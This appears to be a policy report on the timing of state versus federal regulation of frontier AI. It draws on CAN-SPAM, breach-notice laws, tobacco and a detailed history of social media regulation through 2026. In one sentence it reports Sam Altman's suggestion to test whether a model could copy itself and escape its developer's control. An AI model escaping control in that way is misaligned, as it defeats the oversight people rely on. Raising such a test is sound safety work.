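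A marketer usually can't tell from an email address whether its owner lives in California, so under SB 186 a careful company would have needed consent from nearly everyone on its list. The California effect predicts that companies will accept such a rule as the new national standard. Marketers went to Congress instead, because with opt-in they would have lost most of the people they wanted to reach.

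Congress had already considered and dropped dozens of proposals on spam, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004). Marketers lobbied "aggressively" for a federal law before California's could take effect, according to Archie's *Spam Gets Canned* (2003). President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, twelve weeks after Davis signed SB 186 and sixteen days before the California law was due to take effect.

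The federal law kept the opt-out rule, under which a company could email anyone until the recipient asked it to stop. The company had to identify the message as an advertisement and could not disguise the sender or mislead in the subject line. Congress overrode state laws written specifically for commercial email, except for their bans on falsity and deception, but left in place the states' general laws on fraud, trespass and contracts. Holland & Knight (2003) told clients that the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers could enforce the act, but that individual recipients could not sue.

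Appelman (2004), in *New Federal Anti-Spam Law Sets Nationwide Standards for Commercial Email Messages*, called the act a "toothless tiger". For Californians, it was plainly weaker than SB 186, the state law about to take effect. But people in the dozen or so states without a spam law gained some protection, including criminal penalties for certain conduct. Nobody knows whether SB 186 would have worked, since its opt-in rule never took effect.

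California's law also gets too much credit for creating the demand for a federal one. Smith reports that the Direct Marketing Association, which had long preferred self-regulation, announced in October 2002 that it would seek legislation because it worried that fraudulent spam was ruining email as a way to advertise. Davis signed SB 186 eleven months later. California's law probably explains why Congress finished in December 2003 better than it explains why marketers wanted a federal law.

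### Breach notices: every state, but not Congress

California passed the first general law on data breaches in September 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. If someone stole unencrypted personal data, the company or state agency that held it had to tell the Californians affected. The law covered a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a bank or card number with its access code. Companies did not have to send notices about encrypted data, which gave them a reason to encrypt it, though the law did not tell them how to secure their data.

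California's breach notification law attracted national attention in early 2005. ChoicePoint, a data broker, had sold personal data to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. Officials in other states asked why their residents had received no notice, and ChoicePoint then notified people across the country. More than 40 states had breach notification laws by the end of 2008. South Dakota and Alabama passed the last two in March 2018.

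Congress added a breach-notice requirement for health records in 2009 but has never passed a general one. Business groups asked for a single national rule, as the theory of defensive preemption predicts, because the state laws differ. Florida, for example, gives companies 30 days to notify people, while Texas gives them 60. In 2015, 47 state attorneys general urged Congress not to override their laws.

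Complying with the different state laws also cost companies little. A company that meets the shortest deadline and uses the broadest definition of personal data can send much the same letter to everyone. It doesn't have to give up a profitable business, as email marketers would have had to under opt-in. Companies therefore had less to gain from a federal law and were probably less willing to compromise to get one passed.

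Congress has still not passed a general law requiring companies to notify people of data breaches. California's requirement took effect in 2003, and Alabamians had no general state right to a notice until fifteen years later. They often received notices anyway, because companies that had to notify Californians found it awkward to leave other people out. The delay harmed Alabamians somewhat, but less than it would have if no state had acted.

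### What follows for timing

These cases support the claim that a state law can make Congress act sooner, particularly when the law is about to take effect and companies find it expensive. Congress had gone years without passing a general law on email or food labels, but the president signed a federal law on each within a month of the state law's start date. A delayed start date gave Congress a deadline and gave companies time to lobby before anyone could see whether the state law worked.

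The cases are less useful for predicting when a federal frontier AI law will arrive. The four federal laws came between 3 and 13 years after the first state law, or 7.5 years on average. The same range, counted from California's SB 53 in 2025, would put a federal law between 2028 and 2038. That is probably too early, because the range leaves out the two subjects on which Congress has still not acted.

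A strict state law may also leave that state's own residents less protected. If Congress would otherwise have done nothing, Californians lost their opt-in rule because it was strict enough to frighten the industry. A milder law might have lasted longer. People in states with no law are better off with a weak federal rule than with none, so a legislator's view of this trade-off will depend on whether she considers people outside her own state.

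A duty to publish a safety framework resembles a breach notice, because a developer can comply once for the whole country. A state power to block a model's release resembles California's email law, because it threatens something the company badly wants to do. Judging by these precedents, the power to block releases is much more likely to provoke a federal ceiling. But a disclosure law that is inexpensive to follow can also provoke one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors aimed their July ceiling at state laws that mostly require companies to publish and report information.

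### Tobacco, energy and the early internet

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the academics he commissioned used a different set of precedents to consider whether a government should act before harm is clear. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that governments have early "policy windows" for reducing a technology's risks, an idea close to Collingridge's dilemma.

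Supporters of early regulation cite the internet as a missed chance to regulate early. Engineers designed its early protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other. Researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student but did not require structural changes. Businesses then built on the insecure design, and replacing it became impractical.

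That illustrates well how early choices persist, but it is weaker evidence that a law would have helped. Bommasani and colleagues estimate consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP a year, but do not estimate how much of this earlier regulation would have prevented. Strict security rules in 1988 might also have slowed the growth that made the internet useful.

Tobacco is the case closest to a state legislator's problem. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Cigarette companies privately confirmed the danger while publicly casting doubt on it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each pack saying smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Bommasani and colleagues say weaker federal regulation then preempted the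 states' stronger efforts. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The tobacco case supports early disclosure, since smokers could have used what the companies knew. It also shows that an early federal law can do harm if it is weak and prevents states from passing their own rules. A legislator who cites tobacco as a reason to hurry should want Congress to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

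In the energy case, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should have independent experts check what companies know, and should accept modeling as evidence before the damage appears. This supports outside audits of AI developers, but neither the energy case nor the internet case favors states over Congress.

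Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse any bill, and they stressed that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. They gave shorter accounts of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked without crippling an industry. Some commenters on the draft said that AI companies already disclose much more than tobacco companies did. Others complained that the cases generally described policy successes and left out failures. This second complaint is serious because none of the main cases involves a feared harm that never came or an early rule that backfired, so the cases could not have shown that waiting was right.

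### How to spot a picked precedent

The six cases in the table are also a selected sample. Scholars and advocates write about state laws that spread or provoked Congress, but rarely about a law that companies quietly obeyed and no other state copied. Nobody can calculate from famous cases how often early state action leads to a federal law.

Readers can test a single precedent by looking for a similar case that ended differently. Someone who cites CAN-SPAM to prove that state laws force Congress to act has to explain why Congress didn't act on breach notices even after all fifty states had. This report's explanation, that opt-in rules threatened marketers' business and breach-notice laws did not, is plausible, but it comes from comparing two cases after the fact, and a third could overturn it.

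The dates are also worth checking, because an advocate can often choose them. Congress followed California in regulating appliances after four years, counting to its 1978 instruction to the Department of Energy, or after 13 years, counting to the 1987 federal law, so an advocate who wants Congress to look slow will use the later date.

The spread of a state law also doesn't show that the law did any good. General Mills put Vermont's labels on food across the country, which is evidence about packaging costs but not about whether shoppers benefited. Similarly, evidence that governments acted late on social media doesn't show that acting earlier would have helped.

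## What governments did about social media, and when

Before Facebook existed, Congress passed two laws that shaped social media. In the decades since, it has not passed a general law on how platforms treat young users. Most states did little more until the 2020s, and judges blocked many of the state laws that followed. The largest changes to Facebook and Instagram came in August 2026, from a lawsuit that relied mainly on ordinary consumer protection law. Researchers still dispute how much harm the platforms caused, so the length of the delay does not establish how much harm it did.

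### Two federal laws from the 1990s

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it screened messages. A federal court had earlier cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not screen messages, of liability. The two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress removed that incentive in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

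Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". If a customer falsely posts that a restaurant poisoned him, the restaurant can sue the customer but not the review site. Section 230 separately protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. It does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress also excluded some sex trafficking claims.

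The statute also bars liability under any state law inconsistent with it. In effect, it sets a federal ceiling, but Congress imposed no safety duty of its own. In 2010, for example, a state could not have made MySpace pay damages for leaving a bully's posts online, and no general federal rule required MySpace to take them down.

States could still regulate what a company does itself. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes a ruling of October 15, 2026, from the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Georgia had limited the use of personal data to target advertisements at users under 16. The court held that Section 230 did not protect platforms from that limit, because choosing whom to target is the platform's own act. Feeds are harder to classify because the company chooses what to show next but other people made the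 content, and courts have disagreed about them.

The other early law was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which President Clinton signed in October 1998. It requires a website to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. This covers sites aimed at children and any other site that actually knows a user is under 13, which gave general sites a reason not to find out users' ages. Many banned children under 13 and asked new users for a birth date. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) notes that some children get past Meta's ban by entering a false date.

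The federal government enforced COPPA against the social network Xanga, which agreed in September 2006 to pay $1 million to settle charges that it had broken the law. But COPPA did not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17, and Bloomberg Law's *Child Online Safety Laws* (2026) describes the recent state laws as attempts to fill that gap.

### Hearings and promises, 2006 to 2021

In July 2006 the House voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have required schools and libraries that received certain federal subsidies to restrict minors' access to social networking sites. Members were mainly worried about sexual predators. The Senate never voted on it.

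State attorneys general got social media companies to promise safety measures that no legislature had written into law. In January 2008 MySpace agreed with 49 attorneys general on measures such as making minors' profiles private by default, and Facebook made a similar agreement that May.

Concern about mental health came a little later. In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report on social media that described depression among some teenagers who used it heavily. The academy directed its advice to pediatricians and parents.

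Federal officials did take binding action on privacy. The Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against Facebook in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018 after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Congress did not pass a general privacy law afterwards.

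In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research, some of which linked Instagram to worse body image among teenage girls. Frances Haugen, the former employee who had supplied the documents, testified to a Senate committee in October. Facebook had already paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. A group of attorneys general opened an investigation in November.

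Section 230 partly explains why the states didn't act during these years, since it stopped them from making platforms liable for users' posts. It doesn't explain why no state limited night-time notifications to teenagers or advertisements based on their data. State legislatures could have tried either, and they had the same fifteen years as Congress. The record is therefore stronger evidence that both levels of government were slow than that states move quickly when the federal government does not.

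### Four kinds of state law

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing posts because of their political views. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on these laws, *Moody v. NetChoice*, later helped states defend laws concerning children. Under *Moody*, anyone who asks a court to strike down an entire law on free speech grounds must show that a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, compared with its legitimate ones.

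The laws on children began with California's design code in 2022 and Utah's age checks in March 2023. States have since tried four approaches:

- A design code requires companies to consider children when they build a service. California's, modeled on a British code, includes age estimation and limits on dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.
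- An access law makes a platform check users' ages and either get a parent's consent for minors or refuse them accounts.
- A feed law restricts the algorithms that keep minors scrolling. California and New York passed the first of these.
- An app store law moves the age check and the parent's consent to the store. Loeb & Loeb (2026), a law firm, counted four such laws in June, none of them yet in effect.

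The number of states with social media laws depends on which kinds of law one counts. In September 2025, Mealey's *Status Of State Laws Monitoring Minors’ Social Media Access And Related Litigation* (2025) counted 18 states that restricted minors' access, with litigation in ten. A month later, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found eight with bans or parental consent rules. AVPA's *State laws for social media* (2026) counted at least 21 by August 2026, including those with laws on feeds, design codes and related duties. AVPA represents companies that sell age checks, so it has a commercial interest in these laws.

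### Why judges blocked them, and what survived

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and X, brought most of the challenges. In the summer of 2025, NetChoice counted seven states where courts had blocked such laws temporarily or permanently, Scarcella reported for Reuters.

The main ground was the First Amendment. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that no less restrictive rule would serve a compelling purpose. If the law is neutral about content, the state only has to show that it serves an important purpose and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

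Arkansas lost under the stricter approach. Its 2023 law required age checks and parental consent. Judge Timothy Brooks agreed that minors' time online caused "very real problems" but found the law "not narrowly tailored" to them. Bloomberg Government's *Online Age-Check State Laws Run Into Constitutional Headwinds* adds that he seemed to prefer milder methods such as content filters. The court permanently blocked the law in March 2025, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al* lists orders against later Arkansas laws in December 2025 and April 2026.

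A Louisiana judge reached much the same result that December. According to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025), he held that the state would lose even if social media did harm minors, because the state had not shown that its law avoided needless burdens on speech.

Parts of California's design code were still blocked three and a half years after legislators passed it. In March 2026 a federal appeals court lifted the block on the code's age-estimation rules but kept its limits on dark patterns and data use on hold because they were too vague, according to Mayer Brown's *Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026).

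The states began to do better in court in the summer of 2025. In June the Supreme Court upheld age checks for sexually explicit websites. In August it let Mississippi enforce an age-check and parental consent law for ordinary social media while NetChoice's challenge continued. NHPR's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025) points out that Mississippi's law reaches much further, requiring even users of Nextdoor, a site for neighbors, to prove their age. The Court had not ruled that the law was constitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order but thought the law was probably unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reports.

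Two rulings in October 2026 helped the states more. Georgia's 2024 law requires platforms to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify ages and to get a parent's consent for users under 16. A judge blocked it before its start date of July 1, 2025. The appeals court lifted that order because NetChoice had not shown, as *Moody* requires, how the law would work across every site it covered. It had not even listed all of its own members that the law would affect. CBS News' *Appeals court removes injunction blocking Georgia's social media age verification law* notes that the case now returns to the trial court, where NetChoice could presumably offer better evidence.

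The same appeals court gave Florida a stronger win. Florida's law bans accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15, but only on platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with features such as infinite scrolling. The judges thought the law was probably content-neutral and "likely constitutional" as applied to members of the trade group that sued alongside NetChoice, according to Biometric Update's *Florida can continue to enforce age-based restrictions on social media*. They accepted that protection from social media addiction is an important purpose.

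Florida's choice to regulate features probably helped, though the Arkansas and Louisiana cases were also before different courts. Those courts may still disagree with the Florida ruling, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In late August, an appeals court revived NetChoice's challenge to Tennessee's parental consent law, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). South Carolina's design code took effect on February 5, 2026. NetChoice sued four days later, but no court had blocked the code by June.

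Critics also say the laws could do harm even if they worked. Tech Policy Press reports the concern that, under parental consent rules, LGBTQ+ teenagers with unsupportive parents and homeless teenagers without the right documents could lose access to communities they rely on.

### What Congress passed, and what it did not

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care when designing features to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, in a package with an update to COPPA. House leaders never brought it to a vote, partly because some members feared that platforms would remove lawful speech, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

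Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the bill again in May 2025. A House version that December dropped the duty of care and would have overridden state laws on the same matters, so the dispute over preemption extended to children's safety too. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (Benson and Brannon, 2026) still described Congress as considering "whether and how to regulate online platforms".

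The lopsided Senate vote shows that strong support in one chamber does not mean a law is close. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. Platforms have 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent after a valid request from the person it shows, and they had until May 2026 to set up a process for doing so. The act addresses a narrow wrong that almost nobody defends, and it does not regulate the design of feeds or accounts.

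### The lawsuits against Meta

On October 24, 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in federal and state courts. They accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, misleading the public about the danger, and collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023) reports an allegation that Meta knew more than half of its users under 13 had lied about their age. Meta denied the claims.

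The attorneys general based these suits on COPPA and state bans on unfair and deceptive business practices, not on the new state laws. In October 2024 the federal judge held that Section 230 barred some claims about the platforms' features, but she let much of the case continue. The states could challenge Meta's own statements and some of its design choices without holding it responsible for what users had posted.

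New Mexico's own case against Meta was the first to reach a jury. In March 2026 the jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading users and ordered it to pay $375 million (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). In August, according to EPIC, a New Mexico court entered a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta.

The larger group's trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18. Meta settled eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years and lists what Meta has to do for users under 18:

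- limit them to two hours a day by default and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction;
- silence notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours by default;
- hide the number of likes and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- offer a feed that no algorithm has personalized;
- respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content;
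- check ages more reliably, and remove children under 13.

Meta must also pay for an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

The announcement described a proposal that still needed a court's approval. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the judge entered the judgment the same day. Press reports gave different totals because they counted different payments. By PPC Land's breakdown, Meta owes $11.66 billion in guaranteed installments and about $0.53 billion in other payments, and it may owe another $5.02 billion, for a maximum of $17.2 billion. Some reports gave $18 billion because they included more than $1 billion from a separate Texas settlement, which JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes.

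Meta owes the last $5 billion only if its rivals Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under similar limits, through an agreement, a law or an audited voluntary program, and the most profitable of them also owe the states comparable sums. Meta's own limits tighten to one hour per app and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. only if the rivals come under similar limits. NPR reads the arrangement as protection for Meta against losing teenagers to competitors. The arrangement also gives the states a financial reason to pursue those competitors.

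The guaranteed installments come to about $1.17 billion a year, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate reported for the second quarter of 2026. The product changes probably matter more, but they have gaps. Neither messaging nor watching a video longer than 22 minutes counts toward the two hours. The initial time limits last five years. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and suits by individuals and school districts can continue.

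### South Australia goes first, then Canberra

In May 2024 Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, asked Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia's highest court, how the state could keep children off social media. French's report came out in September with a draft bill that would have required platforms to keep out children under 14 and get a parent's consent for those aged 14 and 15.

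Two days after the report, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the national government would legislate. Parliament passed a minimum age of 16 at the end of November, with no exception for parental consent. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to enforce it face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The rule took effect on December 10, 2025, and South Australia never had to pass its own bill.

A legislator could use this as a model for preparing a state law in public and letting the national government take it over. The draft probably sped up the national law, but it was not the only cause. The leader of the federal opposition had promised an age limit in June 2024, so both main parties were already moving toward one. Australia also has no equivalent of the First Amendment, only a narrower implied freedom to discuss politics, and Albanese's party controlled the lower house. American states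 cannot count on Congress to follow so quickly, and courts often block their laws before they take effect.

### Measuring the delay

How long governments took to act depends on which harm one considers and the date one counts from. The table shows the delay on teenagers' mental health, in years rounded to the nearest half. It uses the pediatricians' report of March 2011 as the first documented warning, California's design code of September 2022 as the first state law, and the judgments against Meta in August 2026 as the first binding remedy.

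| Starting point | Years to the warning | Years to a state law | Years to a binding remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook launches at Harvard, February 2004 | 7 | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| Facebook opens to the public, September 2006 | 4.5 | 16 | 20 |
| Instagram launches, October 2010 | 0.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Pediatricians' report, March 2011 | – | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Leaked Instagram research, September 2021 | – | 1 | 5 |

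The remedy came more than 22 years after Facebook launched at Harvard in 2004, but a state passed a law within a year of the 2021 leak. The launch is a poor starting point because Facebook then admitted only students at one university. The 2011 report is a better starting point for judging whether governments ignored a warning, although a single professional report may not be enough to justify a law. The first state law came eleven and a half years after that report.

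The figures in the last column also depend on the choice of endpoint. Mississippi was able to enforce its access law a year before the Meta judgment, and using that date would shorten every figure. For children's privacy there was almost no delay, since Xanga was penalized a few weeks before Facebook opened to the public. The House had voted that same summer for restrictions meant to address sexual predators.

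Australia helps test explanations that blame American institutions for the delay. Its parliament passed the age limit about 14 years after Instagram's launch and two years after California passed its design code. The limit took effect only eight months before Meta's settlement. Yet the national law passed only about six months after Malinauskas's request to French. In both countries, most of the delay came before any government had started drafting a law, when few politicians were asking for one.

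In the United States, litigation then added years. Georgia's law was on hold for more than 15 months after it was due to take effect, and Arkansas still cannot enforce the law it passed in 2023. The attorneys general sued under existing statutes and won a judgment just under three years after filing their complaint.

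## How advocates use the social media record

People who want early rules for AI often argue that governments waited too long on social media and should not do so again. In full, the argument runs:

1. Governments waited many years before regulating social media.
2. Social media did serious harm in those years.
3. Earlier rules would have reduced the harm.
4. AI resembles social media in the ways that matter.
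5. Governments should therefore regulate AI early.

Speakers usually skip some of these steps. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, gave a short version of the argument on May 16, 2023, when he chaired a hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he says that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and has to act on AI before the risks become real. He described the delay and the harm, but assumed that an earlier law would have worked and that the lesson carries over to AI.

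Even if the argument is sound, a legislator who uses it to support a state frontier AI law would still have to show that it applies to catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that her state should act instead of leaving the matter to Congress. Most people who make the comparison are talking about other harms, such as those to children, or about federal law.

### What people think went wrong

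Advocates who agree that governments failed on social media disagree about what the failure was, so they want different things done about AI.

Some advocates think the mistake with social media was to wait for proof of harm. After Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026, Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, said in a syndicated report carried by NDTV that people "had it all backwards" when they released a technology first and checked for harm afterwards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, worried more that mistakes would become permanent. He said that governments had acted too slowly on social media and that many bad decisions "got locked in", which is Collingridge's point about entrenched technologies. Both reasons favor a safety review before release. Marcus asked Congress for one modeled on the Food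 and Drug Administration's, which would require much more than most state frontier laws do.

Others think governments trusted the companies' own research too much. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) draws on his time at Twitter, where he co-founded a machine learning ethics team in 2017. Platforms were then starting to let outside researchers see internal data, but no American law required them to continue. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

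Belli thinks governments now trust AI companies in the same way. Under California's SB 53, he writes, the developer chooses how to test, defines the harmful behavior and publishes its own framework without outside confirmation. Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to check than public feeds, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. He prefers the approach of European food law, which defines "safe" and has public authorities take samples. His examples are chatbots that deceive users or encourage self-harm, but his point about testing applies at least as well to frontier risk. A legislator who accepts it should want outside audits and regard a copy of SB 53 as a weak response.

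House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, told CNN on September 13, 2026, that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI companies to write rules for AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or airplanes.

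A third group blames legal immunity. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who tells a company three times that people are using its app to bully her child. She gets no answer, and after the child's suicide Section 230 prevents her from suing. Graham asked the witnesses whether they agreed that "we don't want to do that again". Altman said yes and added that OpenAI was not claiming the statute's protection.

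*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) explains why Section 230 probably could not shield AI companies from liability for what their models generate. Section 230 covers only what users post, and a generative model helps produce the content. People are already suing AI companies for defamation and wrongful death. A legislature can therefore follow the lesson of social media about immunity without passing a new law, as long as Congress does not create a new shield. This makes the lesson a better argument in a state debate against federal preemption of liability than for a frontier statute.

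Some conservatives also oppose immunity for AI, but they have a different harm in mind. Townhall's *Big Tech Is Going to Get a Lot Bigger* (2026) complains that Section 230 let platforms suppress political speech and escape lawsuits, and warns that AI systems will soon decide "which voices travel and which vanish". The columnist wants platforms to remove less of what users post, whereas Graham wanted them to remove more, so the two could agree that social media did serious harm and still want opposite laws.

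Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace the failure to gaps that Congress left before social media existed. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended a ban on secret databases and a right for people to see and correct their own records. Congress applied those principles to federal agencies the next year but not to companies. It then passed narrow privacy laws, including one on video rentals after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt", a term adapted from software engineering, because each quick fix makes the next one harder. They accept that laws on a few frontier companies may be necessary but count the recent state laws among the quick fixes. They want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data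 protection.

This advice could conflict with the advice to hurry. Ramzanali said in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* that Congress should have passed a privacy law at least a decade ago. A state that insisted on settling privacy first could wait another decade to regulate frontier AI, and a privacy law would do little to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Ramzanali and Lenhart avoid the conflict by asking Congress to start on both at once.

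The gap in privacy law can also be an argument against state rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained at the 2023 hearing that Congress had never set a preemptive federal standard for online privacy, and she wanted one in place as Congress took up AI.

### From a Senate hearing to city hall

By 2023 the argument was familiar enough for a chatbot to imitate. Blumenthal's office had asked ChatGPT how he would open the hearing, and it produced a warning about technology that "outpaces regulation" and the exploitation of personal data. He played a reading of the text by an AI clone of his voice.

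The senators who made the comparison at the hearing wanted federal action. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress could not afford to be as late on generative AI as on social media, because the consequences would be greater "by orders of magnitude". Marcus proposed a cabinet-level organization and suggested an international agency. He made the patchwork argument as well as the social media one, warning that companies might have to train separate models if Missouri and California had different rules.

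Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, may have unintentionally helped the states' case. He said that the committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children online the week before, after the issue had waited almost two decades. He also said that Congress is "not designed for" rapid technological change. If he is right, the need to act early is a reason to look outside Congress.

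Altman resisted the comparison when Senator Amy Klobuchar asked him about false election information. He replied that "this is not social media", because a person uses ChatGPT alone and the output spreads through other services. But he supported regulation on other grounds. He asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models, and he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

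The comparison entered the debate over state frontier laws in 2024, with SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told critics that California had repeatedly filled "the void left by Congressional inaction", and Fortune (2024) reports that he cited data privacy and social media. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) said that lawmakers were still catching up on both. Wiener used social media as evidence that Congress is slow, so his argument needs fewer premises than the standard one. It doesn't depend on how much harm the platforms did or how closely a feed resembles a frontier model.

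In 2025 opponents of the proposed ten-year moratorium used the comparison with social media to defend state power over AI in general. Amba Kak, in AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, said the past decade had shown that it was "close to impossible to play catch up" once harmful business models had taken hold. She was concerned about children, workers, privacy and security flaws. In All Rise News' *'They fold like a cheap suit'*, Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, treated the moratorium's defeat as a chance to stop Meta from offering children chatbot friends.

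Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter urging Congress to reject the moratorium, according to an article on the North Carolina Department of Justice website. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, thought the moratorium might turn out to be the most important part of the budget bill. But it threatened many kinds of state AI laws, so an attorney general who cared only about fraud or deepfakes had reason to sign. The letter is therefore weak evidence that the forty wanted states to regulate frontier developers.

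When New York's RAISE Act passed the State Senate in June 2025, its sponsor Andrew Gounardes compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). His co-sponsor Alex Bores compared AI to social media that November, while he was running for Congress. He told Tech Brew (2025) that he did not want to be adding policies 10 to 20 years "after the fact" again. He was criticizing Congress, although he had written a state bill.

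In a 2026 letter, Bores and the other legislators behind the three state frontier laws urged the leading developers to reach a safety agreement among themselves, but stressed that it would not replace state, federal or international action, according to the California State Senate. Advocacy groups have often had a narrower focus. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* puts the responsibility on Congress, while the Digital Citizens Alliance's *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People* is mainly about children.

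Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic engineer, contrasted AI with social media instead of likening them when he testified to the New York City Council on October 5, 2026. KSAT reports that he said moving fast and fixing mistakes later "works for a photo sharing app" but not for the most powerful technology ever built. Suskind and Belli would surely dispute that it works for the app. Coxon's argument would hold even if social media had done little harm, because it depends on how AI differs from an app.

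Belli also cites the speed of AI adoption as a reason for urgency. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years. Those figures suggest that consumer habits will become hard to change sooner with AI than they did with social media. They are weaker evidence of frontier risk, which depends on what the most capable models can do and how well developers control them.

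Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in the report NDTV carried that she expects states to lead on AI, as they did on social media, because federal rules are "much more difficult". She doubts that limits like Meta's would suit AI, since teenagers also use it for tutoring and homework.

The table sorts eleven of these statements by subject and by the government that the speaker wanted to act.

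| Speaker and date | Main concern | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal, May 2023 | Disinformation, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs | Congress |
| Marcus, May 2023 | Manipulation and unreliable systems | Federal and international agencies |
| Coons, May 2023 | Elections and false information | Congress, working with other countries |
| Wiener, August 2024 | Frontier risk | California, since Congress had not acted |
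| Kak, 2025 | Children, workers and privacy | States |
| Bores, November 2025 | AI policy in general | Congress, though he had also written a state frontier bill |
| Schonander and MacCarthy, June 2026 | Frontier risk and consumer harm | Congress |
| Suskind, 2026 | Children's safety | No particular government |
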